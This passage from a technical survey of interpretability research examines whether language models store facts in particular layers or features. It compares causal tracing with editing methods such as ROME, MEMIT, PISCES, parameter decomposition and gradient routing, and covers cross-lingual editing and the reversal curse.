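"Italy" gets the highest score because all four raise it, though many of the components couldn't give the right answer alone. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One part of a program adds 1 to the score if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the program always subtracts 1.5. The number 6 scores 0.5, 4 and 9 score −0.5, and 5 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive score, although no part of the program tests for divisibility by 6.

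The components also support wrong answers. One subject head raised the score of "basketball" even when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The relation heads favored some countries or cities over others, largely regardless of the subject. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models work this way because several simple contributions are easier to learn than one exact lookup. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a little support for wrong answers does almost no harm when the right answer has a clear lead.

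Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words. Their results show that many components help compute the answer, but not that all four store the fact. For the Eiffel Tower, relation heads and the MLP layers at the last position would raise the scores of many cities, including Paris and Rome, whatever the landmark. They help the model answer with a city, but they don't determine which one. That information has to come through the subject and mixed heads, mostly from the vector at "Tower", which is the vector that ROME changes.

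### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

If each fact were stored mainly in certain layers, editing those layers should work best. Hase and colleagues tested this one fact at a time, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. They took facts that GPT-J could complete correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false one, for example by moving the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They tried every edit at nine of the model's 28 layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success with

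rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

For each fact and layer, they also ran causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores clean activations. They restored the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at one token and calculated what fraction of the right answer's lost probability came back. A layer's tracing result was the largest fraction for any token.

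For many facts, the tracing results peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 still worked, with an average rewrite score of 99%. The correlation between tracing and success at that layer was −0.13, so edits were slightly less successful for facts with a strong tracing result there. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. Over all nine layers, the tracing result alone explained 1.6% of the variation in success, while the choice of layer explained nearly all of it.

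This comparison may make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, layer 28, so the failures there probably account for most of the variation. An edit at layer 28 comes too late because no attention layer remains to carry a change at the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. Almost all the other edits succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

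Further tests by Hase and colleagues largely answer this objection. They found the same lack of connection when they scored edits on rewordings and on neighboring facts, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a different set of facts, or a different way of locating information. They also designed four new editing tasks, some of them closer to what tracing does:

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
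| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make a false answer likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the right answer unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the right answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | With a noisy subject | Make the right answer likely |

The researchers tried the new tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of ordinary training. The choice of layer now explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when ordinary training was used for fact forcing, a task in which the prompt contains the same noise as in tracing. It hardly helped with erasing a fact, although knowing where a fact is stored should be especially useful for that.

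The study covers short prompts about simple facts in two models, the larger with six billion parameters. Within that range, it is strong evidence against using tracing to choose which layer to edit for each fact. It doesn't refute the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. That conjecture would also explain why editing works about equally well at many layers.

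### How one layer can outweigh the others

An edit can succeed in a layer that stored little of the original fact because all the layers add to the same residual stream. Each layer receives only the running total, with no record of which earlier layer added what.

Suppose six layers each add one point for Paris and a seventh adds nothing either way. If an edit makes the seventh layer add ten points for Rome, Rome wins by ten to six. Tracing the original fact would have identified the other six layers, but the edit worked without changing their weights.

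Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so a strong edit to one layer can override what five or ten others have added. They also see a problem with this explanation. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. The layer at which new information is added should therefore matter, and they leave open why it seems to matter so little for these edits.

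Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with a behavior instead of a fact. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch applied this method to 16 random heads, it usually had little effect, which looked like good evidence that the selected heads were special.

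Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each group of heads, instead of using the fixed vectors. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as an edit that could use every head in the model, and the random groups often did just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own, and the earlier method would not have selected any of them. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behavior.

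Truthfulness is a general tendency that affects many answers, so there may be more ways to change it than to change one fact. The experiment still shows that, to support a claim about where a fact is stored, researchers should search equally hard for good edits in other places and find that those edits work worse.

### Knowledge neurons for grammar

Similar doubts apply to knowledge neurons, the few MLP units that Dai and colleagues identified for each fact in BERT. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same search on grammar. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences that test whether words like "that" and "those" agree with the noun in number, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The search found just two units in BERT, one for the singular "this" and "that" and one for the plural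 "these" and "those".

By this method, a rule of grammar appears to be stored in as few units as a fact. Switching off the units changed the probabilities of the words, but usually didn't change the model's preferred word. The search also tended to pick up superficial cues, such as how often words occur together.

Niu and colleagues then gave ROME two tests that the standard scores leave out. If an edit makes the model answer that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit changes the model's answer about what treats a toothache, its answer about what treats "tooth pain" should change too. ROME did poorly on both tests. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

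Part of this dispute is about what "knowledge" means. Chughtai and colleagues argue that recall runs in one direction, from the subject to the answer, which would partly explain why models trained on "A is B" often can't answer when asked about B. By the standard of Niu and colleagues, a model might then not know many facts that it states correctly. A lookup that works in only one direction can still be in one place, so when an edit fails in the reverse direction, that doesn't show that the original fact had no particular location.

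The grammar result is harder to dismiss, because the search finds a few high-scoring units even for grammar, which isn't a fact about the world. Finding such units is therefore weak evidence that they hold a fact. Facts could still depend on a few units, since the same layers could store both facts and grammar.

### Locating and editing in diffusion models

Hase and colleagues didn't conclude that causal tracing is useless. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt. Editing requires knowing which weights to change to get a different answer, and the best place to change them may be elsewhere. On this reading, tracing can be right about activations even though it doesn't help to choose a layer to edit. It also follows that a tracing result and a successful edit can't confirm each other, although many researchers have used successful edits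 to support claims about where a fact is stored.

A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026, and not peer reviewed, extends this point to the whole field. It reports no new experiments but separates three claims about a part of a network: that someone can recover a fact from its activations, that interfering with it changes the answer, and that changing its weights can edit the fact. The survey finds that few studies directly compare any two of these, and that most of those comparisons are between interfering and editing.

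Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, made such a comparison in a different type of model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. It can use the words on both sides of each blank, so the vector at the subject can reflect words that come after it, which is impossible in GPT-J. Park and Jo compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two ordinary models of similar size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Dream and Qwen2.5 are an especially close match because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights.

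In all four models, tracing pointed to the same early site, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Park and Jo then applied MEMIT to 500 facts at once, varying the token position and the layers. In the diffusion models, edits again worked best at the subject's last token and in the early-to-middle layers. They worked almost as well at the subject's first token and much worse after the subject. On average, then, tracing and editing led to roughly the same region, even in models trained differently.

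This agreement is looser than the one Hase and colleagues looked for. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them out. They also didn't test whether tracing a particular fact predicts the best place to edit it. Tracing may identify a useful region for facts in general without locating each one within it.

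The tracing results for the diffusion models were also weaker and spread over more layers than those for the ordinary models. The difference remained when Park and Jo compared only facts that both models in a pair answered with similar confidence. They concluded that recall is more distributed in the diffusion models.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured how distributed it is in LLaDA. They hid the subject with blanks instead of adding noise, since LLaDA's training had used blanks. They then restored activations from a run with the subject visible, and expressed the effect as a share of the answer's lost probability:

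| What they restored | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Any single MLP layer | About 3% at most |
| Attention in the first layer | 24% |
| The next eight MLP layers together | 78% |
| First-layer attention and those eight MLP layers | 94% |

If the eight MLP layers contributed independently, restoring all of them would recover at most about 24%. Restoring them together recovered more than three times as much, so most of the effect depends on interactions between the layers. First-layer attention mattered because it brings the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. When the subject's tokens in that layer could attend only to the words of the relation, 84% of the layer's attention effect remained.

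Restoring ten neighboring layers at a time also showed a second peak, in layers 18 to 25. This peak disappeared when Guo and colleagues examined the layers one at a time, and they attribute it to many small, redundant contributions. Many tracing studies restore several layers at once, so a peak in their results can suggest a storage site where there isn't one.

Their findings also change what a fact's address would be in these models. In GPT-J, one key must work for every question about the Eiffel Tower that begins with its name, but in LLaDA the key depends on how the relation is worded and on whether the prompt names the subject or the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted each edit to many partly hidden versions of a sentence, including some that gave the new answer and hid the subject. This raised LLaDA's score from 22.4% to 63.2% on a test of naming the subject when given the answer.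 They repeated the main analysis on only one other model, Dream, and got similar results.

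## The view that learned features are the right thing to edit

The address view and the spread-out view both describe storage in terms of the network's own parts, such as layers, attention heads and units. In the learned-features view, these are the wrong parts to look at. A fact may seem to be spread over thousands of units only because researchers describe the network one unit at a time, when a single direction can combine all of those units. Supporters of this view therefore first break a network into features, or into small mechanisms that read and write features, and then edit those.

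Supporters of this view start from the observation that a single unit, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Changing that neuron's weights to alter what the model stores about cars would also affect what it stores about animals. Some neurons do stand for one thing, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that these seem to be rare in large language models.

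### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is a likely cause of many polysemantic neurons. A network that represents more features than it has units must use overlapping directions. Suppose two units represent three features: baseball, golf and uranium. The directions are farthest apart at 120 degrees from each other, as with baseball at (1, 0), golf at (−0.5, 0.87) and uranium at (−0.5, −0.87).

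The network reads a feature by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding up the products. When the input is about baseball, the reading for baseball is 1. The readings for golf and uranium are −0.5 each, although neither is present. This is interference, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes it.

| Input | Activation | Readings (baseball, golf, uranium) | After negatives become zero |
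|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Golf | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Baseball and golf | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. When two are present, each appears at half strength, and all three together cancel out. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one, but that share rises to 57% if each occurs in half of all inputs. Giving baseball and golf a unit each would avoid interference but leave the network no way to represent uranium.

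Superposition therefore suits rare features, and the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* used it when their artificial features were rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the network must also be able to tolerate some interference, so frequent features, or features that matter for safety, may need directions with less interference.

In this example, removing golf's direction from every activation is a better way to erase golf than switching off the second unit, which responds strongly to it. Switching off the unit would turn both golf and uranium into (−0.5, 0), so the network could no longer tell them apart. Removing the direction reduces the reading for golf to zero, while baseball and uranium keep 75% of theirs. The 25% loss is the square of their overlap with golf, 0.5. Directions in a real model have thousands of dimensions and can overlap much less, and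 an overlap of 0.1 would reduce the readings by only 1%.

### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

In a trained model, nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few features at a time. It turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and then turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

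f = σ(E · x + b)

x̂ = D · f + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are lists of constants. The list f is much longer than x, so there is room for more features than the model has units. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The function σ turns negative numbers into zero, which *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for comparing language models, uses so that features can only add to the result. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

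loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and the constant λ sets how much this sum counts.

For the golf input (−0.5, 0.87), an autoencoder that has learned golf's direction needs one feature at strength 1, so the second term is λ. If its directions, also of length one, ran along the two units' axes, it would need two features at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, and the term would be 1.37λ. Both versions rebuild the activation exactly, so only the second term favors golf's own direction. A common variant, TopK, omits this term and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

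A researcher or another language model has to work out what each of the autoencoder's features stands for, from the inputs that activate it or the words it makes more likely. The autoencoder also describes only activations, so a further step has to connect its features to the weights.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

A concept such as uranium takes part in many facts. To remove it with ROME or MEMIT, someone would have to list all the facts about uranium that the model knows and edit each one. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, instead remove the concept's features from the weights. Their method, PISCES, edits the value vectors of the MLP layers, which are the units' lists of outgoing weights. A layer's output is a weighted sum of these vectors, so an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also take the vectors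 apart. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers turn each feature's direction into a ranking of words. They keep the features whose highest or lowest words mostly belong to the concept, and check the selection by hand.
2. They multiply every value vector by the autoencoder's first matrix, which scores how strongly the vector contains each chosen feature.
3. They select the vectors that score at least a fraction τ of the highest score for that feature.
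4. In the selected vectors, they replace the feature's score with −μ times the highest score. They then rebuild the vectors with the second matrix and put them back into the model.

For example, if the highest score is 10, τ is 0.4 and μ is 2, the method edits every vector with a score of 4 or more so that its score becomes −20. This does more than delete the feature, because the edited vectors now contribute negatively to it.

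Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 50 questions about each concept, which another language model graded. They measured locality with questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* in the case of Harry Potter, and with MMLU, a general test of knowledge. To see how much knowledge came back, they trained the edited models on text about the concept that didn't contain the answers. They ran the same tests on MEMIT and two methods that rely on further training: RMU, which aims at the model's internal activations, and ELM, which trains small add-on matrices. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's:

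| Model | Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
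| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Gemma, PISCES did much less damage to similar subjects than ELM or MEMIT. On Llama, the differences between PISCES and RMU before retraining were within the margin of error. Less of the knowledge came back after retraining with PISCES than with RMU, although the model still recovered to 65% of its original score. On Gemma, MEMIT's edits resisted retraining about as well as PISCES's did, but they had halved the model's score for following instructions coherently, so general damage may be part of the reason.

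PISCES did best on concepts for which the autoencoder had clear features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and worse on uranium. A feature for sports in general would match baseball poorly. Erasing a concept tended to lower the MMLU score more when many features were selected for it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up each time the autoencoder rebuilds a vector. They left attention unchanged, although they note evidence that it stores some knowledge too.

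Once the autoencoders were trained, the method erased a concept from Gemma with less than a fifth of the computation that RMU needed, and erasing ten concepts took hardly more than erasing one. Training the autoencoders adds considerably to the total.

PISCES removes a concept without replacing it, and it can remove only concepts that the autoencoder has a feature for. An autoencoder might have one feature for the Eiffel Tower and another for Paris, but editing the model to place the tower in Rome would require changing the connection between them. Erasing either feature would also affect everything else the model stores about the tower or the city.

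### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for such connections directly. It splits the weights, not the activations, into simple parts, and the network needs only a few of these parts for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) and used it to recover known mechanisms from toy networks. Their method relied on estimates of which parts mattered for an input, which are often poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these estimates with trials in which parts are missing at random.

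Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a whole language model with a method called VPD. VPD expresses each weight matrix as a sum of parts, in the same form as a key-value memory. Each part reads one direction as its key and writes another as its value. The sum can have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can describe features in superposition.

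Any matrix can be split in endless ways, so VPD needs rules for choosing one. The parts must add up to the original matrix, apart from a remainder that training keeps small, and each input should need as few parts as possible. A second network estimates how necessary each part is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the part by some number m between g and 1 and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. A part must therefore stay whole when g is 1, while removing it, halving it or leaving it alone should all give the same prediction when g is 0.

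VPD chooses some values of m at random and searches for others that do the most harm. Without this test, a decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, which would reproduce the model's answers but show nothing about how the model computes them.

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. Outside its vocabulary matrices, they found 9,972 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many of the parts have a recognizable role. For example, one part in an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another responds to "and", "or" and "but".

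The decomposition is far from exact. With only the necessary parts, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal ruined the predictions.

### Edits made with these parts

To test whether they could edit the model through its parts, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for parts that respond to the beginning of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They chose one in an MLP layer and replaced its write direction with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o", while mostly treating other colons as before. The change to the matrix was rank one, as in ROME, but the read direction came from the decomposition rather than from a chosen prompt.

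Ordinary training could work better than the manual edit. Small add-on matrices trained on 947 examples made the new completion more likely with less effect on other text. Matrices trained on only ten examples did better than the manual edit on the words around an emoticon, but not on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model had a few parts devoted to them.

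*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a more specific edit. In Python code, "import numpy as" is usually followed by "np", and "import pandas as" by "pd". These completions resemble fact triples, such as (numpy, abbreviated as, np). Vigouroux and Sharkey split up only the mechanisms that a model uses for these two prompts and kept the rest of each matrix as one large remainder, which made it practical to work on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary matrices.

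Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 parts, some of which affected only one of the two completions. Removing those parts erased the completions and left the model's predictions for other text almost unchanged. The decomposition had to include ordinary text as well as the two prompts. When they used the prompts alone, removing the resulting parts badly damaged the model's predictions for other text.

They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of parts, one pair in attention and the other in an MLP layer, and adjusted their strength. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They still predicted "np" and "pd" correctly in other contexts, so the edit hadn't swapped the two words everywhere. Swapping is a better test than erasure because damage alone can destroy a completion but is unlikely to produce the other library's abbreviation.

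Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to models with billions of parameters, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, but decomposed only one matrix in each. Their method, ASPD, ties each part of a matrix to a feature in the activations and checks the matrix's output, whereas VPD checks the model's final prediction. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. In one of its MLP layers, a part that reads features for news organizations such as NBC and Fox is strongly connected to a part that writes features for news in general. Together they seem to turn a specific concept into a broader one.

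In Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues deleted the ASPD parts with the most effect on a chosen feature. The resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted the same number of parts at random. VPD's parts did no better than random ones. However, ASPD leaves out VPD's requirement that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, which weakens the case that its parts are the mechanisms the model uses. Also, the test measured changes in features, and changing a feature need not change a fact in the model's answers.

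### Training a network so that its knowledge is easier to find

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. Another approach is to change the training itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

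The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections, or circuit, that could still do it. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model used one unit to detect an opening mark and another to record whether it was single or double. An attention head then found the mark and copied its type to the end of the text. The whole circuit had nine connections, few enough for a person to check each one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

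Making the circuits clearer makes the models less capable. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models had a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary. The circuits they describe carry out rules of code, so it is still unknown whether facts about the world would be as easy to find.

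A cheaper approach is to leave the network dense but decide in advance where it will store a subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by scaling or blocking gradients according to the text the model is learning from. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version in which each weight's training step becomes

w ← w − η · s · ∂L/∂w

where s is 0 or 1, depending on the weight and the text. They set aside some attention heads and MLP units for a subject such as biology. When the model trains on text labeled as biology, s is 1 for the weights set aside and 0 for all the others. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the weights set aside are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains all the weights as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero,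 which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

Labels are never perfect, and this method tolerates labeling errors better than leaving biology out of the training data does. In an experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units for Spanish. Spanish stories without a label still mostly changed the reserved weights, probably because those weights were already the best at predicting Spanish. The share of unlabeled Spanish that leaked into other weights fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

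In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, reserving weights for biology slowed learning of other subjects by only 6%. Once the biology knowledge was removed, restoring it took seven times as much training text as it did after RMU. But the developer has to choose the subject before training begins. The method also stores a whole subject in one region without organizing the facts inside it, so it wouldn't help someone correct a single fact about biology later.

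### Unstable features, rebuilding errors and small models

If features are the network's real units, two attempts to find them should give roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those trained with the loss given above. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activations, but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

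Parameter decomposition has a similar problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from different random starts, the directions in one run had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their closest match in another, where 1 means identical. Vigouroux and Sharkey got much closer agreement, but on only two prompts.

Unstable features can still be useful for editing. Two autoencoders might split the concept of baseball into different features, and erasing either set could stop the model from answering questions about baseball. Successful erasure would then be weak evidence of how the model stores the concept. Wang and Veitch's tests on random attention heads similarly showed that an edit can succeed without identifying a special location. Two people who erased the same concept could also change different weights.

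The number of features also depends partly on researchers' choices. A larger autoencoder tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so someone erasing a model's knowledge of baseball has more features to find. VPD seems to avoid this. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

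Rebuilding a model from its features can introduce large errors. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of one layer, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. How much such errors matter for editing depends on the method. PISCES puts rebuilt vectors into the model, errors included, so it edits only the vectors that contain the concept most strongly. The emoticon edit changed one part of the matrix and left the rest exactly as it was. Both methods still leave in the weights any knowledge that the decomposition missed.

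Most of these demonstrations are also on models far smaller than those in general use. PISCES has worked on a model with 8 billion parameters, but it erases whole concepts. Parameter decomposition allows finer edits, and the most precise one so far swapped two abbreviations in a model about the size of GPT-2 small. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this an easy case because each completion is a short, memorized sequence. A model may also have redundant mechanisms for the same task, and a decomposition can miss some of them because the others are enough to reproduce the answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect removing knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing text that covers all the ways the model uses a fact and in designing the edit.

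## Whether a network stores each concept once

In a database that stores each city once, editing a city's row changes the result of every query that uses it. A network that stored each concept once would behave similarly. If someone used an English question to change the network's answer for the capital of the United States, the change should also appear when the question is in French, starts from the city's name, or reaches the city only through another fact. In language models, the change appears for some of these questions but not others.

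### One person in two roles

The networks that Hinton described in 1986 store a concept more than once by design. They have a separate group of units for each role in a proposition, such as the person who acts and the person acted on. John is therefore a pattern in one group in "John hit Mary" and a different pattern in another group in "Mary divorced John". Hinton recognized that this looks wasteful. It also doesn't explain how the network could connect the two patterns to the same man. A programmer would use one symbol for John everywhere and record his role separately.

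Hinton accepted the copies because they help with retrieval. Suppose a network has to recall a proposition from the clue that John is the one who acts. If the clue consists of "John" and "someone acts" as separate items, it also fits propositions in which someone else acts on John. The network may therefore need a pattern for John as the one acting, even if it also has a pattern for John on his own. Similarly, completing "c-ip" requires finding words that begin with c, not all words that contain c, i and p. A computer program can store John in any form and leave the search to a separate procedure, but in a network the pattern itself has to cause the retrieval.

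Hinton suggested connecting the copies by giving each concept one standard pattern and adding a mechanism to translate between that pattern and the role-specific ones. His family-tree network had no such mechanism. It used one set of weights for Colin as the person in the question and another for Colin as the answer, so changing one set would not change the other. The network could complete a fact only from its first two parts. Hinton would have preferred it to fill in any missing part, but that required a larger network, which would have learned more slowly.

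### Features that several languages share

Some of the best evidence that concepts are shared comes from prompts that mean the same thing in different languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit the paper calls multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in the simplified circuit for every prompt.

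A feature could be active in three languages without having the same effect in each, so the researchers also changed the features. They replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was answering. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. These results would be expected if the model stored each concept once. However, the researchers changed activations, not weights, and the synonym features had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt.

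For a broader measure, they translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

For example, if each version activates 100 features and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or about 43%. The researchers compared the results with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while middle-layer features were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. The increase was especially large for English-Chinese and French-Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

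The overlap also depends on the length of the text. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the last sentence of an English paragraph usually shared more features with its French translation than the first sentence did. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern. Jermyn and Gurnee concluded that the model builds up a fuller representation, common to both languages, as it reads. If so, results from whole paragraphs may overstate how much languages share in the short prompts that researchers use to edit facts.

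Other models also share features across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found common directions for grammatical number, gender and tense in two models with 8 billion parameters. Removing only the multilingual features reduced a classifier's performance to near chance across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found shared circuits even in models trained without English or any other dominant language, which suggests that sharing doesn't depend on translating everything into English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the multilingual features often have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

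### Edits that don't carry over to another language

If a model's answers about a fact depended on such shared features, an edit made in English should also work in Chinese. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) defines an edit as successful if the model's most likely answer to the translated question is a translation of the new answer, and its answers to unrelated questions in the other language stay the same.

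Edits often fail the first part of this test. *CLM-Bench* (2026) compared English and Chinese edits and found that an edit in one language changes the model in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one needed for the other. The edits were also independent and additive, which helps explain why editing in both languages can succeed where a single edit fails.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies two reasons an edit made in one language can fail in another, which resemble the two parts of the rank-one formula. The edit may have little effect on the other language's representation, as it would if the keys for the two names hardly overlapped. Or it may change that representation in a different direction than an edit made in that language would. The second problem remained across languages and layers, even when the researchers chose the layer separately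 for each fact. Making the representations of different languages more alike helped edits spread, but didn't consistently make them succeed.

These failures could occur even if the model didn't store the fact separately in each language. For example, if the new answer is the English word "Rome", ROME's search may find a vector that favors that word without using the features for the city that other languages share. Failed transfer is therefore better evidence about what these editing methods change than about how the model stored the original fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks* covers only methods that treat a layer as a key-value memory and leaves open whether other approaches would do better.

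### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this with facts they learned in training. They invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 on sentences about them. One set of sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another put the description first. Each set included 30 wordings of every fact, all in the same order. The researchers then asked new questions in both orders. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

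| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

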